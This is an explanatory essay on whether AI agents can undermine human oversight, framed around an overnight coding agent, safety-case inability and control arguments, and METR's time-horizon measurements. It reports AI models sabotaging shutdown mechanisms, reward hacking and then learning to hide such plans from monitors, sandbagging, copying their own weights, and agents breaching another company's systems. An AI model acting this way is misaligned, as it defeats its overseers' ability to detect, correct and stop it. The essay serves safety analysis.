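# Can AI systems undermine human oversight? How the answer changes with longer autonomy, and which thresholds can be measured

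## What does it mean to say that an AI cannot undermine human oversight?

One of the main reasons companies have had for thinking their advanced AI systems are safe is that the systems lack an ability that serious harm would require. This is called an inability argument. For example, a system that cannot mislead, evade or disable the people and tools monitoring it will not get far with anything harmful before somebody steps in. The argument is appealing mostly because it does not depend on trusting the system to behave well. But it will not hold indefinitely, because AI systems keep gaining abilities and people keep leaving them to work alone for longer.

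Suppose a software company asks an AI coding agent at seven in the evening to move its billing code to a new database and have it working by morning. The agent can read and edit the company's code and run programs on its servers. Nobody watches it work, but a separate program logs each action and raises an alarm at anything unusual. At nine the next morning, two engineers will review a summary of about three hundred changes. When a customer asks whether this is wise, the company answers that the agent could not have tampered with anything unnoticed.

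### The agent and its overseers

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write, translate and summarise, or produce working code. A model alone turns an input into an output. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools and let it carry on by itself. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which wait for a question or an instruction. The extra software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, significantly affects what it can do, so any description of a model's abilities refers to what it can do with a particular set of tools.

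Oversight means the people, tools and procedures for monitoring an AI system and correcting or stopping it. Here that includes the alarm program, the two engineers, and anyone who can cut off the agent's access at two in the morning. An AI system undermines oversight when it misleads the overseers, keeps them from seeing what matters, or leaves them unable to correct or stop it. Putting a false line in the morning summary would count, as would making a change that locked the engineers out.

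Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during the system's work, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterward or is part of policy and governance, and it is meant to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to prevent the next one. By these definitions, the company's limits on what the agent may touch are control, and the nine o'clock review is oversight. The alarm is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as preventive oversight, but they point out that preventive oversight ultimately needs a control to act through, so the alarm can prevent a failure only if someone or something responds to it.

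Manheim and Homewood also require that overseers be able to detect failures, which is a harder condition to meet. An audit of the log helps only if the auditors can work out from it what happened. Two engineers who have three hundred changes to review before a morning meeting may well approve them all, and then the company has something close to what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer of human oversight".

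As the pair complain, regulators and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. The wide sense of "oversight" is more useful for asking what an AI could undermine, because an agent that got past its limits and an agent that fooled its reviewers would both have defeated the people responsible for it. The distinction still matters when judging evidence, because proving that an agent cannot exceed its permissions does not show that it cannot fool a tired engineer.

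### "Could not" and "would not"

A coding agent might tamper with oversight because a person tells it to, but the more common worry is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users do not want. Misalignment does not require malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes two ways in which training can produce it. First, the goal that developers reward may not match the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went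 to the old spot. A coding agent working overnight might likewise alter the tests if it has learned "make the tests pass" when its developers meant "make the code work".

Whether a system is misaligned depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, while the company's "could not" is a claim about capability, meaning what the system can do when it tries. If a locksmith can open most of the doors on his street, a year without burglaries is good evidence of his character but doesn't show how skilled he is. A hundred quiet nights with the coding agent are some evidence of what it tends to do under those conditions, but very little evidence of what it could do.

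A model that fails a capability test may lack the skill, or it may have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also not have asked in the right way. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation, and a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

Bengio and colleagues also treat the deployment environment as a factor in loss of control, particularly criticality (how important the systems are that the AI touches), access (the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection) and permissions (what it may do, such as execute code or make payments). The billing system rates fairly high on all three. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for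 AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had coincided outside the laboratory. It was referring to an incident that summer in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that these factors are not independent, since greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does.

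### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

A company that wanted to defend its overnight agent properly would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six industries in the United Kingdom use the method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. In that version, the probability that the AI causes a catastrophe during a stated period of use, called the deployment window, must stay below an acceptable level, for example 0.1 per cent.

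*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The company's claim is that the agent could not tamper unnoticed. Its evidence might be a month of trials in which testers did their best to get a bad change past the alarm and the engineers. The argument has to explain why the results of those trials should hold tonight, and most of the difficulty is in this step. A critic will look for a defeater, which is a reason that, if true, would break a step in the case, such as that the engineers in the trials knew to expect something. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to have independent experts write up such objections as a "risk case" and to review it alongside the safety case.

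Safety cases for AI are still more of an ambition than a routine practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to Lee and colleagues, the difficulty arises because engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and sometimes only after people have started using it.

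Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that could go into the case, and explain them by asking how someone might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The overnight agent | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant who cannot walk yet. | It could not do serious damage even with no limits and nobody watching. | The system lacks the necessary abilities in every setting it could realistically end up in, and goes on lacking them throughout its use. |
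| Control | He is in jail. | It could do damage, but the limits, the alarm and the review would stop it. | The safeguards hold even if the system pursues its best strategy for getting past them. |
| Trustworthiness | He could steal the diamond but is strongly committed to the law. | It could do damage and will not. | The good behaviour that testers saw carries over to rare and unfamiliar situations. |
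| Deference | A security firm guards the diamond, and the owner takes the manager's word for it. | A trusted AI adviser has judged it safe. | The adviser's judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and it gives them honestly. |

The company's answer to its customer looks like an inability argument but is partly a control argument. A strict inability argument must hold even if the AI runs on unmonitored servers with no restrictions, but the word "unnoticed" assumes that someone is watching. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of argument are closely related, because a control argument has to show that the AI is incapable of evading the safeguards, and it does so by the same steps as an inability argument. Every control argument therefore contains an inability argument, and that is the argument that needs checking when a developer says that its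 AI cannot undermine oversight.

### The premises

Written out, the inability argument is short.

1. Serious harm through route R requires ability A.
2. Tests show that the model lacks A.
3. So the model cannot cause serious harm through R.

The argument is valid, since an AI cannot use a route that requires an ability it lacks. We still need to check whether the route requires the ability and whether the AI lacks it, which are quite different questions.

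For the overnight agent, let R be a harmful change to the billing code that survives until customers lose money. Let A be the ability to write such a change so that neither the alarm nor the engineers catch it. The premise that R requires A is mostly a claim about the company. It holds as long as the alarm works and the engineers read the changes they are given. If both engineers are off sick one morning and a manager approves everything unread, the premise fails although the model hasn't changed, because any harmful change would get through, however clumsy. The company can make the premise false by cutting staff, widening the agent's permissions, or giving the agent so much work that two people can no longer check it. It can also raise the skill that R requires by improving review.

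The premise that the model lacks A can only hold for one model at one date with one set of tools. Clymer and colleagues describe how to support it. Testing directly for a catastrophe would be dangerous, so a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) chooses proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not cause the catastrophe. For the threat that an AI might survive and copy itself across the internet while earning money, one example proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The developers then train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. They must argue that this training brought out whatever ability the model had, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is roughly as good as the AI and its users at thinking of routes to harm.

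None of that is easy to show. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure has several possible explanations. A test result can also suddenly stop applying to the model in use. Many companies rent their models from a developer, and Lee and colleagues note that such models may change without notice and outside the renter's control.

The conclusion also covers only route R. To conclude that the AI is safe, the company needs a list of all the routes that matter, but Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some.

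Suppose the company is 95 per cent sure that the route requires the ability, and 90 per cent sure that the model lacks it. The chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so the argument by itself supports no more than 85 per cent confidence that the route is closed. Actual harm would be less likely than 15 per cent, since it would also require a propensity and an opportunity. But an argument with that much doubt cannot by itself show that the risk is anywhere near as low as 0.1 per cent. Developers can add other arguments or keep a safety margin between the model's measured ability and the level they think dangerous, so that a modest error in the test does no harm.

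### Which abilities, and how much of them

What should stand in for A? Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that bear on loss of control. They mean by this a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. (The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets the bar lower: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.) The seven are:

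- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using many kinds of tool, and reaching short-term and long-term goals in spite of obstacles;
- deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions;
- theory of mind: inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning;
- situational awareness: getting and using information about itself, about how people can modify it, and about where it is running;
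- oversight evasion: circumventing or disabling monitoring;
- persuasion: convincing people to act in certain ways or to believe certain things;
- autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

The list is not exhaustive, and experts do not agree on which combination, or how much of each, would be enough. The seven abilities are also not equally useful for building an inability argument. The software company is paying for agentic capabilities, so developers will not be able to argue for long that their systems lack them. Persuasion may be irrelevant to a route that relies only on code. An inability argument needs only one missing ability, provided that the route requires it and tests can measure it. The best-known published inability case, from researchers at Google DeepMind, is based on stealth and situational awareness.

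Situational awareness includes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with enough evaluation awareness could behave differently in tests than in real use, which would weaken the evidence about every other item on the list. Tests for deception and oversight evasion have a different problem. Bengio and colleagues define both as behaviour, so a test that finds neither may show what the model tends to do without showing what it could do.

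All of these abilities come in degrees, so "the model lacks A" means little until someone specifies how much of A would be too much. A capability threshold does this by setting a level of ability at which a developer or government must act differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company judged its model Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and obliged it to apply stronger safeguards.

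Setting a threshold for undermining oversight is harder. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures. They also warn that abilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well, so a model could cross even an agreed threshold unnoticed. The route premise adds another difficulty. A model whose concealment two attentive engineers would catch every time could still escape notice if the only oversight is a summary that nobody reads, so a threshold of this kind has to specify the overseers as well as the model.

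## Which early reasons for confidence still hold?

In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told BBC listeners that machines might one day think more intelligently than people. He mentioned keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and people have offered the same reassurance ever since. Turing himself did not rely on it. He introduced the idea with "even if we could", and in another talk from about that year he predicted that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

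In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why a working off switch might not be enough. Machines already acted far faster than people at some tasks, so people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished. As a result, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he does not sense what position he is in. Stopping a machine in time similarly requires information about what it is doing, as well as a switch.

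Likewise, someone at the software company can cut off the overnight coding agent's access at two in the morning, but will only do so if the alarm sounds. The argument that we can switch the agent off therefore assumes that oversight is working, so it cannot be evidence that the agent is unable to undermine oversight. People can intervene too late even when the machine is slow. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with too many unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

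Laboratory results have since added a second difficulty. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. A researcher interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control described models changing code to avoid shutdown as part of a "gradual erosion of human oversight" that is already under way. The models Palisade tested interfered with a mechanism inside a test, and the experimenters could still turn off the computers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki give other reasons why an off switch may not suffice, including systems spread over many machines and people's dependence on them. For example, a company that runs its billing through an agent can't send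 bills if it turns the agent off.

Developers can still switch off a model running on their own computers, if someone knows it is necessary and can accept the consequences. The other early reasons for confidence were based on the model's own limitations.

### Planning and staying on task

Many researchers doubted that language models could plan at all, and some of the best evidence came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In 2023 the group reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, produced a workable plan for only about 12 per cent of standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a required order. In 2024 the group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved about 98 per cent of the ordinary block problems, but fewer than a quarter of problems that took twenty steps or more.

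After that, it was hard to defend the claim that AI systems cannot plan, and the claim became that they cannot keep track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues made this claim in February 2026, writing that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Loss of control, they wrote, would probably require agents to carry out complex plans over extended periods. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

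This was a fair description, but the same passage reported that the length of tasks agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, an argument that relied on agents being limited to short tasks would not hold for long. By the end of 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems.

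Agents are still less reliable than their best results suggest. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a proposal to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. An agent's unreliability protects the company when a botched attempt to tamper with the log sets off the alarm, but if the failure looks like an ordinary bug, the agent may get to try again the next night.

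### Copying and maintaining itself

If a model could copy itself to other computers and pay for them, its developer might not be able to shut it down. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, to see whether they could do this. ARC Evals found them ineffective at replicating on their own, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The result was reassuring but preliminary, because the testers had done fairly little to draw out the models' abilities. They could not train the models for the tasks, and they did not have the final version of GPT-4.

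Two years later the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true of nine families. The Institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but could already do many of the tasks involved and were improving quickly.

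In a 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues judged that a large gap remained between these demonstrations and robust persistence. For example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The review also described a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Its chart of replication results showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both about a year old or more by then.

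If models can do each part of replication, their failure to complete the whole is only limited reassurance, because the overall success rate can stay low until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replication takes five steps, that a model gets one try at each, and that success at one step does not affect the others. A model that succeeds half the time at each step completes all five 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3 per cent. If it improves to 90 per cent at each step, it completes all five 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent. Real models may get more than one try, which would raise their chances.

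The newest evidence is more about whether agents can keep themselves running than whether they can copy themselves. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs drawn up with more than a hundred participants, cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as demonstrations that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. People launched these agents deliberately, so they did not escape. But it is no longer safe to assume that an agent could not support itself if someone has equipped it to do so. The survey treats recent experiments on replication and shutdown as early evidence about some of the abilities involved in a full loss of control, but not as evidence that current systems could cause one.

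Models' apparent inability to get past the identity check is partly due to a safeguard that cloud companies maintain. If these companies stopped checking who their customers were, models would be closer to replicating even if their abilities had not improved.

### Keeping a secret

The last reason is that an AI that tried to undermine oversight would give itself away. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that when models show such behaviour, they typically fail in basic ways or get caught. This reason is the most recent because nobody needed it while the others held.

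Much of the evidence came from models that write out their reasoning before they act. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the Singapore survey, describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored. Anyone who read the reasoning could see its plan. When the developer then trained the model to avoid such plans, it kept making them but learned to disguise them.

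That result damages the argument more than a single failure normally would. The first model had been under no pressure to conceal anything, so its openness was evidence about its propensity to conceal, but people had treated it as evidence about its capability. A modest amount of the wrong training was enough to make a model conceal things. Anthropic has since tested directly whether its models can keep secrets, and has had to revise its safety argument as the models improved.

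### How experts worded their judgement

Many of the individual reasons for confidence have weakened. Expert bodies have changed their overall verdict too, but less than the evidence has changed.

In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* found "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose" a risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether that would change within several years. Some thought loss of control in that period implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because of what was at stake.

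The second report, published in February 2026, presents the judgement as its own finding rather than citing a consensus. Bengio and colleagues see "early signs" of the relevant abilities, though "not at levels that would enable loss of control". They add that models would have to use several abilities together, in sequence and over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not do.

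The 2026 edition of the Singapore survey appeared in July. Singapore AISI kept the first edition's statement that current abilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", and dropped the quotation about consensus from that section. Two other changes seem more telling:

- In 2025 the risk depended "heavily" on AI's ability to undermine control, and in 2026 it depends "partly" on it. The new edition gives more room to people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, and to a slow transfer of economic and political influence to AI systems.
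- There are now "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had concluded that the elements of loss of control had already occurred together outside the laboratory. The Panel uses a less demanding definition of loss of control than Bengio and colleagues do, so its conclusion does not directly contradict the earlier reports.

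The reassuring sentence deserves less weight than its repetition suggests. Both Singapore editions cite the international report for it, so the three documents are closer to one judgement than to three. Both editions also state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. If so, the confidence that models lack the abilities for loss of control must come partly from elsewhere, such as how clumsy the observed attempts have been. That is a reasonable basis for judging today's models, but it would not support a safety case with a target of 0.1 per cent.

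### Limits on power instead of ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, would not be much troubled by any of this, because their confidence never depended on AI remaining weak. They accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide the worry into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually give up on preventing the first step and try to prevent the second by ensuring that a very powerful AI would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, because even an extremely capable AI can hold little power if nobody gives it any.

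They do not mean that a person should approve every action. Reviewing everything would destroy most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer would become a rubber stamp, or a less careful competitor would win. They look instead to methods that engineers already use:

- audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when something departs from the expected;
- "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires;
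- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset limit;
- actions that people can reverse.

For the overnight agent, this would mean a copy of the old database, no access to payroll, and an automatic stop if customers' balances began to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a commercial reason to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" would not be put in charge of a factory. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. They also admit that market pressure was arguably not enough in social media, where harms were hard to trace to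 a product and regulators were slow. Where markets fail, they support regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurement settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because observation will not resolve it in the same way. They regard deception by an AI as an important engineering problem, since better AI also helps to detect it and defenders can examine a model's internals.

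In safety-case terms, this is mostly a control argument, and Clymer and colleagues showed that a control argument contains an inability argument. Here, the inability argument is that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the problem of control is much more tractable if that is true. To make the premise testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

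The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters that bear on the first prediction. The professionals still had a clear lead in mid-2025, but the field moves so fast that this evidence is already old. Even a tie would fit the prediction, since we would expect one if people are near the limit. If AI systems took a clear lead, that would cast serious doubt on that premise.

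Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move without justification from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies", since effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It also denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that some of the pair's policies may be right for other reasons. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, asks what will be left for human brains to do once machines take over brain work, as they once took over muscle work. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. A sympathetic review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, notes that calling AI "normal" in this sense still ranks it with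 major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

The plan works if people grant AI systems their power, but in 2026 agents broke into other companies' systems and gained access that nobody had granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they already place the primary defence against misalignment outside the model, in measures such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, and the incidents don't show that such defences are hopeless. The incidents do mean that the first step in their chain depends on what models can do as well as what organisations permit.

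Their account of how systems earn trust has a similar weakness, because Conway and Moltbook did not have to satisfy a cautious institution before anyone released their agents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that companies may be pressured to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good record on minor tasks is weaker evidence that it can be trusted with major ones.

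Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended their thesis without retreating from it. By September 2025, disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had made many readers more sympathetic to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that these readers might have misunderstood the thesis, because a view of where AI is going should not depend on one product. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not be enough to discredit it. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, also denied that any capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. If they are right, developers can still use a threshold to decide when to tighten their safeguards, but how dangerous a model is on either side of it will depend largely on what people have connected it to.

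## How is autonomy measured, and how fast is it growing?

The claim that agents lose track of long tasks is hard to check without a definition of "long". Most people who discuss the question now use a measure from METR, the non-profit testing group that examined GPT-4 before its release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed describing an AI by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. People usually quote the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the human working time for tasks that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

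### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one of four engineers fails and the others take one, two and four hours, the length of the task is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

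Next, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers connect the AI to tools, adjust the setup on a small practice set of tasks, and then run the AI six times on each task in a larger test set. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI succeeded by cheating.

METR then fits a curve that predicts success from task length. If t is the human time for a task and p is the AI's chance of completing it, the curve is:

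log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂(t) rises by one each time the task length doubles, so METR is assuming that every doubling cuts the odds by the same factor. METR estimates a and b separately for each AI.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs on half-hour tasks and 20 per cent on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the task length doubles four times. If each doubling reduces the odds by the same factor, it halves them. The odds are then 2:1 at one hour and 1:1 at two hours, so the agent's 50 per cent horizon is two hours, while its 80 per cent horizon is half an hour.

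A real fit uses far more data. METR's more recent public release covers 228 tasks and 24,008 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). But the curve still has only two adjustable numbers for each AI, and METR (2026) has warned that the 80 per cent horizon is therefore not an independent estimate. Getting better at very hard tasks can even shorten an AI's 80 per cent horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

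A 50 per cent horizon can average over tasks that an AI always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore complete a particular two-hour task every time, and the average would not show whether tampering with the billing code is such a task.

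### Difficulty, not running time

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI runs or can safely be left alone. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, makes the same distinction before extending METR's trend. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent left running overnight might finish an engineer's eight-hour task within a few hours. It might also spend the whole night failing at a task that would take the engineer twenty minutes.

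Many independent short tasks also do not count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because solving the last problem doesn't require remembering the first. The overnight agent's three hundred changes would require only a modest time horizon if they were separate small repairs, but a much longer one if they formed a single migration in which each change depended on the ones before it.

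Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that human projects become easier to divide as they get longer. People can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month of work fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Cotra, who works at METR, wondered whether agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If so, one agent's horizon could considerably understate what a team of agents can do.

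### From four minutes to a working week

METR's first study found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of about 3.3 each year. That rate is an average over six years, and growth since 2024 has been faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got results that were generally within its earlier margins of error. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* notes that the usual straight-line fit to the new data gives a doubling time of about four months.

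METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Source |
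|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The speed of growth surprised even people who track it professionally. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November figure of about 40 hours, or one working week, falls between her two forecasts.

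*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A developer planning its safeguards should probably allow for another tenfold increase within a year, although the data do not show that one is coming.

### Too few hard tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about thirteen months of progress. If a rule had required new safeguards at, say, 20 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had reached that level.

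The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the length at which an AI fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Only 19 of METR's tasks had estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same winter, describes even the enlarged set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

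As models come to solve most of the tasks in a set, small decisions in the analysis begin to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

The November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks help, but METR can't assume that a 200-hour task is as much harder than a 20-hour task as a 20-hour task is than a two-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian tested this kind of assumption on the existing 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for AIs, so going from a three-minute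 horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for older models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth itself. When they scored the AIs on a general scale of ability, without converting the scores into hours, the results were almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart does seem to reflect real software ability, even where the conversion to hours is questionable. But the longest of those 228 tasks take people about 30 hours, and there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond that. Finding out would require results from enough longer tasks.

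### Whose hours?

Time horizons are based on how long tasks took a rather small group of people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calculated that the first study used 286 successful human attempts on the 97 tasks that covered most of its range, or about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most of them would not win. They knew little about the code they were working on. When METR compared people like these with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the later set and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

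METR acknowledges the lack of context and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. The software company should therefore not assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace a week of its senior engineer's time. Likewise, a tampering task that would take an outsider a week might take the senior engineer a day.

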